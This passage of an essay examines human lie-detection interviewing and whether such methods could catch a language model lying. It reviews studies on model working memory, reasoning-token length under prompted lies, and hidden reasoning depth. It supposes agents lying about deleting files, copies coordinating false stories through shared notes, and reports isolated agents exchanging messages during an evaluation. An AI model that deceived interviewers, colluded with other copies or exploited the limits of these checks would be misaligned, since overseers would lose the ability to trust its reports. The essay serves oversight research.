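Brennen and Magnussen accept that training raised accuracy to about 75% in the best-controlled studies, but they still consider it too early to use the methods in practice. No later meta-analysis seems to have replaced Mac Giolla and Luke's estimate. The closest recent one, *A Meta-Analysis of Field Studies on Criteria-Based Content Analysis* (2025), covers the checklist method in real allegations of child sexual abuse, where interviewers did not impose extra cognitive load or prepare unexpected questions.

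### One liar in a hundred

Even if 76% is right, what it means for a suspect depends on how many people in his position are lying. Experiments usually test equal numbers of liars and truth-tellers, but airports and asylum offices do not receive equal numbers. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-analyzes Bond and DePaulo's data to examine the implications of testing equal numbers.

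Suppose 10,000 travellers pass through a checkpoint and 100 of them are lying about their trip. An informed observer is right about 76% of the liars and 76% of the honest travellers. He flags 76 liars, and also 24% of the 9,900 honest people, which is 2,376. So he flags 2,452 people, and 76 of them, or 3.1%, are liars. The general formula is

share of flagged people who are lying = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

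where p is the share of liars among everyone interviewed, h is the share of liars whom the observer flags, and f is the share of honest people whom he flags. Here that is 0.01 × 0.76 / (0.01 × 0.76 + 0.99 × 0.24).

A traveller the observer flags is three times as likely to be lying as one chosen at random, but the observer would still be wrong about 97 of every 100 people he accuses. Total accuracy doesn't show this, since an officer who waved everyone through would be right 99% of the time and catch no liars.

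| Share of interviewees who are lying | Flagged people who are lying, at 60% accuracy | Flagged people who are lying, at 76% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 10% | 14% | 26% |
| 30% | 39% | 58% |
| 50% | 60% | 76% |

The bottom row is closer to a police interview in which other evidence already points to the suspect. The methods therefore look better suited to detectives than to border officers, although a detective with good reason for suspicion has less need of them. He may also overestimate p. If he thinks half of his suspects are lying when only a tenth are, he will take a flag to mean a 76% chance that the suspect is lying, when the real chance is 26%.

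The officer could protect honest travellers by flagging only the most suspicious cases, but he would then miss most of the liars. Brennen and Magnussen give figures for Criterion-Based Content Analysis that assume the upper end of its estimated effect. By those figures, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of lies would also label 75% of true statements as lies, while one high enough to mislabel only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies. At the checkpoint, the strict threshold would flag 99 honest travellers and at most 9 liars. With a d′ of 1.4, like that of the informed observers, the officer would catch about 18 liars for the same 99 honest people, assuming that the usual bell-curve model holds at such a strict threshold. About 85% of the people he flagged would still be honest.

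He could also send everyone he flags to a second interview with a different officer. If the two judgements were independent, 58 liars and 570 honest travellers would fail both, and the share of liars would rise to about 9%. They probably wouldn't be independent, since a traveller whose poor memory made his first account thin is likely to give another thin account an hour later.

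## What the interviewer assumes about the suspect's mind

Each of these methods depends on the interviewer choosing something that honest people can do and liars can't. In asking the thief where the cinema's exit was, the detective guesses that a man who sat there would remember and that a man who didn't would not have thought to find out. He seldom has data on either guess, so he imagines having spent the evening at the cinema and asks himself whether he would know the answer. Then he imagines inventing the alibi and asks himself whether he would have prepared for the question.

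The interviewer can do this because he and the suspect have the same kind of mind. Both would remember the door better than the lamps, and both would rehearse a story from beginning to end.

An interviewer's assumptions about a suspect's mind can be wrong even when the suspect is human. Walczyk and colleagues warn that telling suspects to hold eye contact may not work with Japanese people and others whose customs discourage it, since it could make the honest ones very anxious too. In the library experiment, telling a plan backwards seemed to strain honest students more than liars. Researchers can discover such mistakes by asking participants how hard a question was and by comparing liars with an honest group, but a detective questioning one suspect has nobody to compare him with.

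Guessing what a suspect will find difficult is riskier still with a language model, because it can reread the story it has already written, whereas a person telling a story backwards has to work from memory. Some human judgements of difficulty may still apply. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) cites research by de Varda and colleagues in which models wrote longer reasoning for problems that took people longer to solve. But a question that is easy to solve can be hard to lie about, and the interviewer needs to know how hard it is to lie about.

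### A simple model of capacity

A little algebra shows how much the interviewer has to know. This model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities in a real suspect. Let C be the suspect's mental capacity, t the cost of telling the truth, l the extra cost of lying, and q the demand that the interviewer adds. An honest suspect copes as long as t + q is no more than C, and a liar copes as long as t + l + q is no more than C. The liar alone fails when

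C − t − l < q ≤ C − t

If C is 10, t is 4 and l is 2, the added demand must be between 4 and 6. If C is 100 and t and l stay the same, the added demand must be between 94 and 96. The range is two units wide in both cases, because its width is always l.

But the second range is much harder for the interviewer to hit. Suppose his estimates of difficulty can be wrong by up to 10%. A question he thinks is worth 5 is worth somewhere between 4.5 and 5.5, so it always falls in the range from 4 to 6. A question he thinks is worth 95 could be worth anything from 85.5 to 104.5, and only two of those 19 units are in the second range. If every value is equally likely, he will hit that range about one time in ten.

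The interviewer also loses the ability to check his questions by trying them on himself. If his capacity is 10, he can try a question that takes 5, but he would fail one that takes 95 whether he was lying or not. To find out whether an honest suspect could answer it, he would have to test suspects whose honesty he already knew.

The range also moves if the effort of telling the truth changes. Suppose the events happened a year ago and recalling them honestly takes 6 units of effort instead of 4. The added demand must now lie between 2 and 4, so a question that adds 5, which would have been ideal for a fresh memory, overloads the honest suspect. If telling the truth takes more effort than lying, l is negative, and only the honest suspect will fail some questions.

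The calculation keeps l at 2 for both suspects, but lying might not take the same effort for a mind with ten times the capacity. Such a mind might tell more elaborate lies, which would widen the range, or lie with almost no effort, which would eliminate it.

### People who differ

Suspects also differ in capacity. Suppose their capacities follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of s. After the interviewer adds his task, an honest suspect has C − t − q of capacity left, and a liar has l less than that. The two groups' averages therefore differ by l, and each group has a standard deviation of s, so the separation between them, d′, is about l/s. The table shows what happens when t is 4, l is 2 and the added task is worth 5, in the middle of the useful range.

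| Spread of capacity (s) | Separation (l/s) | Honest suspects who fail | Liars who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 40% | 60% |

The separation between liars and honest people, l/s, does not depend on the added demand, q. A harder task makes more of both groups fail. With a spread of 2, raising the task from 5 to 7 would catch 93% of liars but also wrongly flag 69% of honest suspects. At best, the task reveals a difference that already exists. This is one reason added load may do little with people, as the experiments on response times suggest. An unexpected question instead raises l, the extra demand of lying, and so increases the separation. That may be why such questions have done somewhat better than added tasks.

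The interviewer can also reduce s by comparing each suspect with himself. In Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves*, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers says strangers are hard to judge because an observer can't compare their behaviour with how they usually behave. Walczyk's group built this comparison into a procedure called Time Restricted Integrity-Confirmation (TRI-Con). The examiner announces the subject of the next few questions so that honest people have the relevant memories ready, but doesn't reveal the questions. He words each one so that its target is unclear until the end, and asks for a quick answer of a few words. He also asks questions whose true answers he already knows, and uses the responses as a baseline.

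In one test of TRI-Con that included rehearsed lies, a statistical procedure separated liars from truth-tellers with up to 89% accuracy. In another, witnesses to filmed crimes told the truth, lied spontaneously or told rehearsed lies, and the procedure put 69% of them in the right group, compared with 33% expected from guessing. TRI-Con combines several techniques, so these results can't show how much the baseline contributed. Walczyk and colleagues also think it is far too early to estimate how often methods like this would misclassify honest people.

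A tester can also clear a language model's memory and ask the same question again, whereas a person would remember his earlier answers. Morales and colleagues put each of their questions to the same model up to 20 times and found negligible differences between complete passes through the questions. Individual answers still varied, because these programs choose their words partly at random. If that variation has a standard deviation of 4, the average of 16 runs has a standard deviation of 4/√16, or 1, and the separation rises from 0.5 to 2.

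This helps only if the model lies on most of the runs. If it lies on one run in ten, the average effect of lying falls from 2 to 0.2, and 16 runs give a separation of only about 0.2. The tester also still needs to know what the model's honest answers look like, which was his original problem.

### Buying time

In the model so far, an overloaded suspect makes mistakes, but he may be able to take longer instead. Let C now stand for the work he can do in a second. An honest answer takes (t + q)/C seconds and a lie takes (t + l + q)/C. With the same values as before and no added task, the truth takes 0.4 seconds and the lie 0.6, so the lie takes 50% longer. With an added task of q = 16, the truth takes 2.0 seconds and the lie 2.2, which is only 10% longer. Neither suspect makes a mistake, although the task is more than either could do in one second. The interviewer can still look for the delay,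 but the added task makes it harder to notice.

People in interviews have limited scope for this, because a long pause can look suspicious. A language model may have more scope. Many models work through a problem in reasoning tokens, units of text written before the final answer, and they can write more of them when the problem is hard. Users often can't see this reasoning. Morales and colleagues point out that, as of September 2026, OpenAI's programming interface withholds the reasoning but reports how many tokens it took.

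To test whether lying makes a model's working longer, researchers had three models (Google's Gemma-4-e4b, Qwen-3.5-9b and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B) each answer 210 multiple-choice questions with four options. For each question, they told the model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or a "bullshitter" who speaks without regard for the truth. The table gives the typical length of the liar's and the bullshitter's working as a multiple of the truth-teller's, calculated from the published differences.

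| Model | Liar | Bullshitter | False answers when playing a liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.1 | 1.1 | 96.3% |
| GPT-OSS | 2.0 | 2.1 | 97.3% |
| Qwen | 3.1 | 4.0 | 97.5% |

The models nearly always managed to give a false answer, so the effort of lying showed in the length of their working and hardly at all in mistakes. Gemma skipped the working in 28% of its truthful answers but only 6% of its lies. On one question, GPT-OSS identified the right answer in its working, ruled it out because a liar could not give it, and picked one of the other three. These steps look much like those that psychologists describe in human liars.

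The third role, the bullshitter, makes that interpretation doubtful. Morales and colleagues predicted that it would need the least working, because someone who doesn't care about the truth doesn't need to keep track of it. But it needed more than the truth-teller in all three models, and more than the liar in Qwen. Part of the extra length may have nothing to do with suppressing the truth. Some of Qwen's working was about what its role required, and some was about whether the instruction was a test of its safety rules. The models' training to be honest may also have made any untruthful role harder to reconcile with the rest of their instructions.

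The bullshitter may have been a poor control. A role-player who picked answers at random would be right 25% of the time, but Gemma was right 12% of the time, Qwen 41% and GPT-OSS 76%, so the models seem to have understood the instruction differently. In any case, the models had been told to lie.

 A model that lies unprompted would have no role to work out, so its lies might cost less.

A tester could try limiting how much reasoning a model may write, so that it makes mistakes instead of reasoning for longer. Morales and colleagues set no such limit. A limit might change the behaviour under test, since they cite a finding by Yuan and colleagues that models were more likely to be honest when they had to reason for longer.

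### Lies the liar believes

Self-deception may be an easier way to lie than taking longer. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes his own false story shows no signs of conscious lying and avoids its mental load. He may also face milder punishment if people find out. In the capacity model, self-deception reduces l to zero, so adding a task will not distinguish the liar from an honest person.

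Believing his own story would not protect him from every method. A thief who has convinced himself that he was at the cinema still never saw the exit. He may also deny being at the warehouse more freely than a calculating liar would, because he no longer knows what to avoid, and the camera footage will still contradict him.

Critics have doubted whether self-deception counts as lying, or whether it happens. Vrij (2011), in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, objects that people who believe their own stories are not lying. He also disputes von Hippel and Trivers' claim that people are quite good at detecting lies, which matters because hiding the signs of a lie helps little if nobody can read them. Bandura (2011), in *Self-deception*, raises the old paradox that a person would have to believe something while knowing it to be false. Von Hippel and Trivers had already answered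 that the mind is divided, so a person may hold the truth in unconscious memory and the falsehood in conscious memory. Fridland (2011), in *Reviewing the logic of self-deception*, thinks the language of self-deception creates logical difficulties, and prefers to speak of beliefs that people form because they want to.

The evidence on mental load is thin. Scientific American reported research in which teenage boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular over time, but that concerns the rewards of confidence. Dunning (2011), in *Get thee to a laboratory*, finds the theory plausible but says many psychological findings oppose it. He suggests that people deceive better by not caring about the truth. Morales and colleagues expected a similar role to be the easiest for their models, but it was not.

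Humphrey (2011), in *It takes a thief to catch a thief*, adds a drawback of self-deception that von Hippel and Trivers left out. People who are blind to their own deceit probably lose insight into other people's. If he is right, an interviewer who judges questions by imagining himself in the suspect's place needs to be honest with himself about how he lies.

### The interviewer's own limits

The interviewer needs spare mental capacity too. He has to listen, remember, plan the next question and decide whether he believes the answers, often while watching the suspect's face. In a 2021 experiment by Hanway and colleagues, people who had to follow a recorded interview closely, with or without planning questions, remembered less of it accurately than people who had no instructions.

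Giorgianni, Vrij and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of the Interviewer's Cognitive Load on the Quality of the Forensic Interview*, tried to vary interviewers' cognitive load by changing what they could see. Six volunteers went on a mock secret mission and described it on camera. Three told the truth, and three lied about where they met their contact, who it was, what was in the package and where they hid it. 120 students and staff each played the interviewer for one of these accounts. Half watched the video with sound, and half only listened.

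| | Sound only | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|
| Correct details recalled | 41 | 39 |
| Follow-up questions proposed | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Truths recognised | 53% | 20% |
| Lies recognised | 70% | 50% |
| Total accuracy | 62% | 35% |

Interviewers who only listened to the suspect asked more questions, including more open and probing ones, and judged better. Giorgianni and colleagues conclude that seeing the suspect hampers the interviewer, and suggest that a second interviewer could listen from another room and propose questions.

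It is less certain that load caused the difference. The two groups remembered about equally well and reported the same mental effort. Pictures may instead have drawn the viewers' attention to gestures that have little to do with lying. Viewers who mentioned the amount of detail in an account were more often right, and the liars' accounts were on average half as long as the honest ones. An accuracy of 35% is well below chance, which suggests that some of the six volunteers looked misleading on camera. In Bond and DePaulo's much larger collection of studies, accuracy was 54% both with and without pictures.

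An interviewer who can barely keep up will find it hard to think of good surprise questions or remember which facts he is holding back. Against a suspect with much greater mental capacity, his own limits could decide the outcome.

### Three views of a machine that deceives

One view is that a machine lacks the limits these methods exploit. A language model can consult the whole interview in its context window, the text available to it when it produces its next word, so it doesn't have to hold a false story in mind. It doesn't get tired or watch the detective for signs of doubt. In the capacity model, C is so large that no question falls in the useful range. The strict form of this view is wrong if lying puts any measurable load on a machine. A weaker form, that the limits exist but a human interviewer can't reach them, is harder to refute and would become more plausible as machines improve.

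Others expect machines to have limits of their own, which testers can measure even if they can't imagine them. Morales and colleagues come close to this view when they treat the number of reasoning tokens as a counterpart of human response time. A tester who takes this approach doesn't need to know which questions are hard for a model. He asks it the same questions when it is honest and when it is lying, and looks for a difference. But he must first get the model to lie, and lies told on instruction may differ from the spontaneous ones he wants to detect. Morales and colleagues say that their results don't yet establish the token count as a detector of spontaneous deception. They found differences between groups of answers and did not test how well the count identifies a single lie.

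The methods may also never have depended mainly on working memory. Vrij and Leal's move away from imposing load partly supports this view for people. The thief with ten incriminating facts to worry about runs the same risk of contradiction even if he keeps a written list. On this view, a machine that doesn't know what the interviewer knows is in the same position, however large its capacity. Withholding evidence could then work on a machine even if asking it for a story in reverse is a waste of time.

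The interviewer has to know what an honest machine could answer. A person who was at the cinema on Friday remembers something of it, but a language model that starts afresh has no record of what another copy did yesterday unless someone supplies one. If an interviewer asks it why it deleted a file, an honest "I don't know" may sound like evasion. The interviewer can give it the log of yesterday's work so that it has a fair chance to answer, but the log may contain the evidence he meant to hold back.

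## Which processing limits language models have

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. For each token, the model can use everything in its context window, including its instructions, the interviewer's questions and its own earlier answers. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Each layer uses a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier tokens.

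Attention gives every earlier position in the text a score for how relevant it is to the next token. The model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of what the positions contain. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the weight on the passage the model needs as

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + the sum of e^(s) over all other positions)

where s* is the score of that passage and s the score of each other position.

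Suppose a model said early in a long conversation that a job finished at 9:40, and the interviewer asks for the time again. If each statement counts as a single position, and the 9:40 statement scores 15 while 32,000 other tokens score 0, that statement gets 99% of the attention weight. If the model also said 9:55 somewhere, and that statement scores 15 too, the 9:40 statement gets only half. With three such rivals, it gets a quarter. A few similar statements therefore take far more weight from it than 32,000 irrelevant tokens do.

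Text in a language model's context window doesn't fade as a person's memories do. So if a model has anything like a limited working memory, the limit must be in how it retrieves earlier text or uses what it retrieves.

### The N-back task

Psychologists often measure working memory with the N-back task. A person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter N places earlier. In the 2-back version, the sequence b, d, b ends in a match. The sequence b, d, f, b does not, because the earlier b is three places back. Someone who remembers seeing a b but not its position may answer "match" anyway. Psychologists call a repeated letter in the wrong place a lure.

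People get worse as N grows because they have to hold and update more letters. A language model has every letter in its window, which could make the task trivial. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Gong gave each model three solved examples and then a sequence of 24 letters, filling in the correct answers to earlier letters so that one mistake could not cause the next.

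The table gives d′ for telling matches from non-matches. The medians for N = 2, 3 and 5 come from Gong's figures for the individual models.

| N | Median d′, 15 models | d′, largest model (Qwen2.5-14B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 4.28 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 2.42 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 1.15 |

The fall in the median from 2.57 to 0.52 is equivalent to an unbiased judge going from about 90% correct to 60%. Model size helped a lot when the task was easy and less when it was hard. Like people, the models mistook lures for matches. In the 2-back version, they answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures one place away from the right position, but to only 4% of other non-matches.

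### Finding the letter and reading it

Two explanations predict these errors. Attention may be too blurred to pick out one position from its neighbours, so the model reads the wrong letter. Or attention may land on the right letter, but content from other letters gets mixed in and makes the answer wrong. Sharpening attention should help if the first explanation is right, but removing the other letters' content should help more if the second is.

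Each layer of a transformer runs several attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel. To find the heads that most affected the answer, Gong ran each model on two sequences that differed in a single letter and copied one head's output from the first run into the second. A head was important if this restored much of the first run's answer. Gong then checked where the five most important heads attended when a model missed a true match. They attended to the wrong place in a median of only 16%, 7% and 8% of misses at N = 2, 3 and 4.

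Lures caused errors in a different way. When a model fell for one, its attention was usually on the lure, as one would expect from heads that search for a matching letter wherever it is. The model then had to use the letter's position to reject it. Gong trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell matches from lures using the model's internal activity. Given a random match and a random lure in the 2-back version, the probe ranked them correctly nearly every time, while the model's own answers did so 63% of the time, so the model made little use of the information in its internal activity.

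A probe can pick up information that doesn't affect the answer, so Gong also changed the models' internal activity directly. Sharpening the attention of the three most important heads raised d′ by a median of about 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letter stood at each position other than the correct one raised d′ by a median of 0.60, with improvements in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen information had no effect. This is strong evidence that competing content causes much of the difficulty. The method isn't a practical fix, because the experimenter has to know where the correct letter is.

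The evidence from attention is weaker for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, than the medians suggest. Its important heads were off target on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. Gong found that larger models spread the task over more heads, so examining five of them may reveal less. The intervention still worked well in this model, raising d′ at N = 3 from 1.60 to 3.38.

Gong's models gave wrong answers by mistake even when their internal activity contained the right ones, so this mismatch does not prove that a model is lying.

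### Blurred attention and misunderstood instructions

Gong had earlier favoured the explanation he later found inadequate. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (Gong and Zhang, 2024), he and Zhang trained tiny transformers on the task from scratch and mostly analysed models with one layer and one head. As N grew, accuracy fell and attention spread more widely over the letters. They inferred that this spreading might cause the limit, though most of their larger models were more than 95% accurate.

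The 2026 experiments confirm that a single attention layer is limited, because it has no later step in which to compare two letters. A second layer can remove this limit. Gong's small models with two layers and learned position codes had a d′ of at least 6.4 at every N he tested. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* that a two-layer transformer can learn such tasks perfectly, while much larger models trained on ordinary text still struggle. The larger models' weakness seems to come from what they learned rather than from their basic design, so a developer might be able to remove it with training.

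Another possibility is that some models misunderstand the task. A 2024 study concluded that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, had a working-memory limit of about three items, much like a person's. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, repeated the test on GPT-3.5 and several other models, and asked them to name the letter they were comparing. The weakest, told to look two places back, consistently looked one place back, which in a person would mean they had misunderstood the instructions. A middling model started correctly but drifted to the easier task halfway through.

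The best of them, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time on 2-back and 93% on 3-back. After worked examples of gradually increasing difficulty, it still classified 84.75% of letters correctly on 10-back. A model that always answered "different" would have scored 67%, because 16 of the 24 letters were non-matches, but the result still indicates a limit well above three.

Gong's results hold up fairly well against this objection. He checked which version of the task each model's answers fitted best, and it was the wrong version in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at N = 4 or more. Hu and Lewis also made the task easier by having models write down the letter they had retrieved. When they had models recite the last few letters before each answer, even the weak models improved greatly.

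None of the 15 models Gong tested was among the most capable available at the time. They come from three families and date from 2019 (GPT-2) to 2024. He warns that his account of individual attention heads may not apply to models with more than 14 billion parameters. His results therefore don't show whether 3-back would overload the best models of 2026.

### Old versions of the same fact

A liar who changes his story has to remember which version is current. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested a similar ability, without any lying, in models with up to 637 billion parameters, including commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok families. Each model read a stream of updates, like successive blood-pressure readings for one patient, and had to report the latest value for each of 46 items, with 3 to 400 updates per item.

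Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of old values. Models usually erred by reporting a value that had since changed. The decline remained when Wang and Sun held the length of the text constant, so the old values themselves caused it. Accuracy fell less in larger models, and the largest models as a group still did fairly well at 400 updates, but a bigger context window made no significant difference. Telling a model to ignore the earlier values barely helped.

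People suffer from the same interference, but Wang and Sun cite research in which people's performance stops getting worse after a certain point. They attribute this to people's ability to detach an outdated value from an item before learning the new one. They suspect that models lack this ability. If so, a model would be more likely than a person to return to an abandoned version of a story.

Liu measured how much a single contradiction can lower a model's accuracy. Each test hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and then asked for the code. The five models were very small by current standards, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. When the surrounding text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, four of the five stayed at 97% accuracy or higher, and one of them did so up to 32,000 tokens. When other codes for rivers, dogs and the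 like filled the same space, that model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

Most of the harm came from statements that gave a different code for the same thing. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without such a contradiction and 25% to 52% with at least one. Liu found that how much attention remained on the correct statement predicted the drop in accuracy far better than text length did. The experiment did not change attention directly, so it can't prove that the lost attention caused the errors.

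A model that lies about what it did may have both the true record and the false story in its context window, a combination that gave Liu's models trouble. It could then give the true answer by mistake, a little like the human participants whose practised truths intruded on their lies. But an honest model would also make mistakes if an interviewer filled its window with contradictions, so the interviewer would learn something only if the false story produced more conflict than the honest one.

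### Long transcripts

Stronger models also do worse when they have more to read. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. With about 8,000 tokens of background, most models completed more than 70% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96%. Accuracy dropped quickly as the background grew. At the longer lengths, the frontier models were two to three times as accurate as models with publicly available parameters.

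*CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new material from a text and apply it. Most solved 25% to 35% of the tasks when the text had fewer than 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% when it had more than 32,000 (roughly 24,000 English words). Longer reasoning helped more of the models at these lengths. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model built to choose among fixed options, all lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens and made least use of evidence near the middle of the text.

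Researchers disagree about whether a longer input is enough by itself to make a language model perform worse. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes two models that failed long problems even though they had found all the evidence and could solve the short versions. Some experiments that support the view that length alone is harmful hide the added text from the model's attention but still count it toward the length. Liu found that hiding the text was itself harmful. At 32,000 tokens, it lowered one model's accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. Liu's evidence is convincing for looking up a fact, but he accepts that length may still hurt reasoning.

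Text can also disappear altogether, because a context window has a fixed size. When the material in *LOCA-bench* exceeded the limit, the earliest part dropped out and the agents had to use their tools again to recover it. An agent that has worked for days, whether honest or lying, may therefore have lost the record of what it first said and did, unless it kept notes.

### Working things out without writing

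A model that is allowed to write out its reasoning can use the text as a notepad. Otherwise, it has to do all the work inside a forward pass, the single run through its layers that produces the next token. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) concludes from theory and experiments that the number of layers strictly limits how many steps of reasoning a model can perform this way.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used a kind of maze to measure how long a path models can trace internally. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model sees all the connections and the end of one path, and must name the first stop on that path. Nothing near the centre reveals the answer, so the model has to trace the whole path. The researchers lengthened the paths until the models did no better than guessing.

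Without writing out the steps, a small transformer trained from scratch managed three steps, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five after further training on the task. GPT-5.4 managed seven after seeing only a few examples, since OpenAI does not let outsiders train it further. Models that learned to write out the steps solved mazes of 20 steps, the longest tested. Model size helped much more with the number of paths than with their length, so a model that can compare many facts at once may still fail at a chain of eight deductions.

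These figures could be too high because a model passed a given length if it did detectably better than chance, even if it was often wrong. They may also be too low because training on a single path length, with credit only for the right final answer, teaches the method poorly. Xu and colleagues cite work by Saparov and colleagues in which small models practised on short and long problems together and solved at least 15 steps almost perfectly.

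*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) found a much lower limit on a different task, in which models followed a set of rules from one state to the next. They failed completely when a prompt asked for two steps in a row, and largely recovered when they could write down the result of the first. The number of steps models can do without writing down intermediate results therefore depends heavily on the task, and neither three nor seven is a fixed limit.

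It may also grow. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a measure of the longest chain of unwritten computation that a model's design permits, and argues that some new designs would make models much better at reasoning that nobody can read. It discusses reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may pass text through the same layers more than once. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has said that the model's computation is less than twice as deep as that of GPT-4, released in 2023. But OpenAI's other recent models may have been shallower than GPT-4, so according to the paper, Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

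None of these experiments involved lying, but they suggest which lies would be hard for a model that can't write notes. Suppose a model deleted a file at 9:40 and claims it was running tests at the time. If an interviewer asks which test was running, an honest model with a log can look it up. The liar has to work it out from the start time it gave, the order of the tests and how long each took. That takes perhaps three steps, which the model can probably manage, but an interviewer could ask a question that takes more. The longer question would be no harder for an honest model that had the answer in its log.

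If the model may write before answering, most of this difficulty goes away. It can prepare after hearing a surprising question, while a person has to prepare before the interview because he can't leave the room. The model's normal situation is closer to that of the suspects in the earlier example, who received the questions an hour in advance, than to an ordinary police interview.

### Separate conversations and separate copies

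An ordinary conversation does not change a model's parameters, so the next one starts with an empty context window. Thousands of copies of a model can run at once, normally without access to what the others have written. Two copies that an interviewer questions separately are like the pairs who had to invent a lunch together, though their identical training may lead them to the same guesses.

Developers have good reasons to remove this isolation. An assistant is more useful if it remembers last week's work, so many systems store notes in a memory file and insert them into later conversations. Agents that split a large job need to message each other. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files during an evaluation.

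An interviewer therefore needs to find out what each of two copies could read and write before comparing their accounts. Suppose isolated copies that are lying would agree on an unexpected detail 50% of the time, while honest copies with access to the same log would agree 90% of the time. A disagreement would then be five times as likely from lying copies as from honest ones. If the lying copies could share notes, they might agree as often as the honest ones, and the comparison would not help tell them apart.

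Shared notes also carry a risk for the liar, because copies of a model that coordinate through a file leave text that an investigator may find, whereas two thieves can agree on an alibi in person and leave no record. A false story in the notes may also contradict a true log elsewhere, and competing statements of this kind caused errors in Liu's experiment.

### Human limits and their counterparts

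The table sets each human limit that interviewers try to exploit beside the closest thing that a language model has.

| Human limit | Nearest machine counterpart | How alike they are |
|---|---|---|
| Storage: a person holds a few items for a few seconds | The context window holds the full text until it reaches its maximum length | Weak. Models can reread, though the oldest text may drop out |
| Interference: similar memories compete | Similar statements in the window compete for attention and corrupt the answer | Close in small models. Larger models resist better |
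| Preparation time: a person has to rehearse before the interview | Reasoning tokens let a model prepare after hearing the question | Strong only if the tester forbids written reasoning |
| Fatigue: a person tires during a long interview | Accuracy falls as the window fills | Partial. A new conversation restores it at once |
| Coordination: suspects in separate rooms can't confer | Copies start without access to each other's text | Strong, unless they share files or messages |
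| Knowledge of the evidence: a suspect doesn't know what the detective holds | A model has only its training, its context window and whatever its tools can reach | Strong, unless its tools can reach the evidence |

A detective who talked at length about the weather would only add neutral text, which barely affected the performance of Liu's models. Conflicting versions of the same events would impair a model more, but police interviewers have good reason to avoid introducing them when questioning people, since they also confuse the innocent.

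The last row depends least on how a model processes text. Unlimited memory wouldn't let a model determine for certain what evidence the interviewer holds, just as a written list of ten facts wouldn't let the thief. But an agent may be able to find that evidence by searching the company's files or reading the system's logs, so an interviewer who wants to hold evidence back has to store it where the agent's tools can't reach it.

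## Interview-style tests of lying in language models

If lying takes extra work, a language model that can reason in writing should write more before it lies. All three models that Morales and colleagues tested did this. Gemma used 10.3% fewer reasoning tokens as a truth-teller than as a liar, GPT-OSS used 50.9% fewer, and Qwen used 68.0% fewer. But several things other than the effort of lying could have caused the difference.

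One is the format of the questions. Each had one right option and three wrong ones, so a model telling the truth was finished once it had found the answer, while a lying model still had to choose a wrong one. Gemma sometimes ranked the wrong options to find the "strongest" lie, and Qwen reasoned that a liar does better with a plausible falsehood. Williams and colleagues found that people also slow down when they have more than one lie to choose from, so choosing a lie does take extra work, but the amount depends on the question. A yes-or-no question leaves only one possible lie, so the gap might be smaller.

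Models may also need extra reasoning to work out how to play an unusual role, which could be why those told to speak without regard for the truth reasoned for about as long as the liars, or longer. But Morales and colleagues also told every model to think carefully, step by step. That instruction is hard to reconcile with disregard for the truth, and GPT-OSS sometimes used tokens trying to resolve the contradiction. An equally odd but truthful role, such as a pedant who states only facts, would be a fairer control. If the pedant's reasoning were as long as the liar's, the extra tokens would have little to do with lying.

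The kind of question mattered too. When Gemma had to apply a rule to a case, its lies took 22.7% more tokens than its truthful answers. When it had to say what most people believe, the difference was only 1.6% and not statistically significant. Morales and colleagues suggest that questions about common beliefs take too few steps for the effort of lying to show. An interviewer who asks a model for a simple fact may therefore learn nothing from the length of its reasoning.

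The experiment compared averages and left out the answers in which a model failed to play its role, so it can't show whether a tester could detect a single lie. If an honest answer from Gemma typically takes 300 tokens, a lie takes about 334, but a slightly harder question could easily add more than 34 tokens. A tester who sees 334 tokens can't tell whether the model lied or the question was harder without knowing how many tokens an honest answer to the same question takes.

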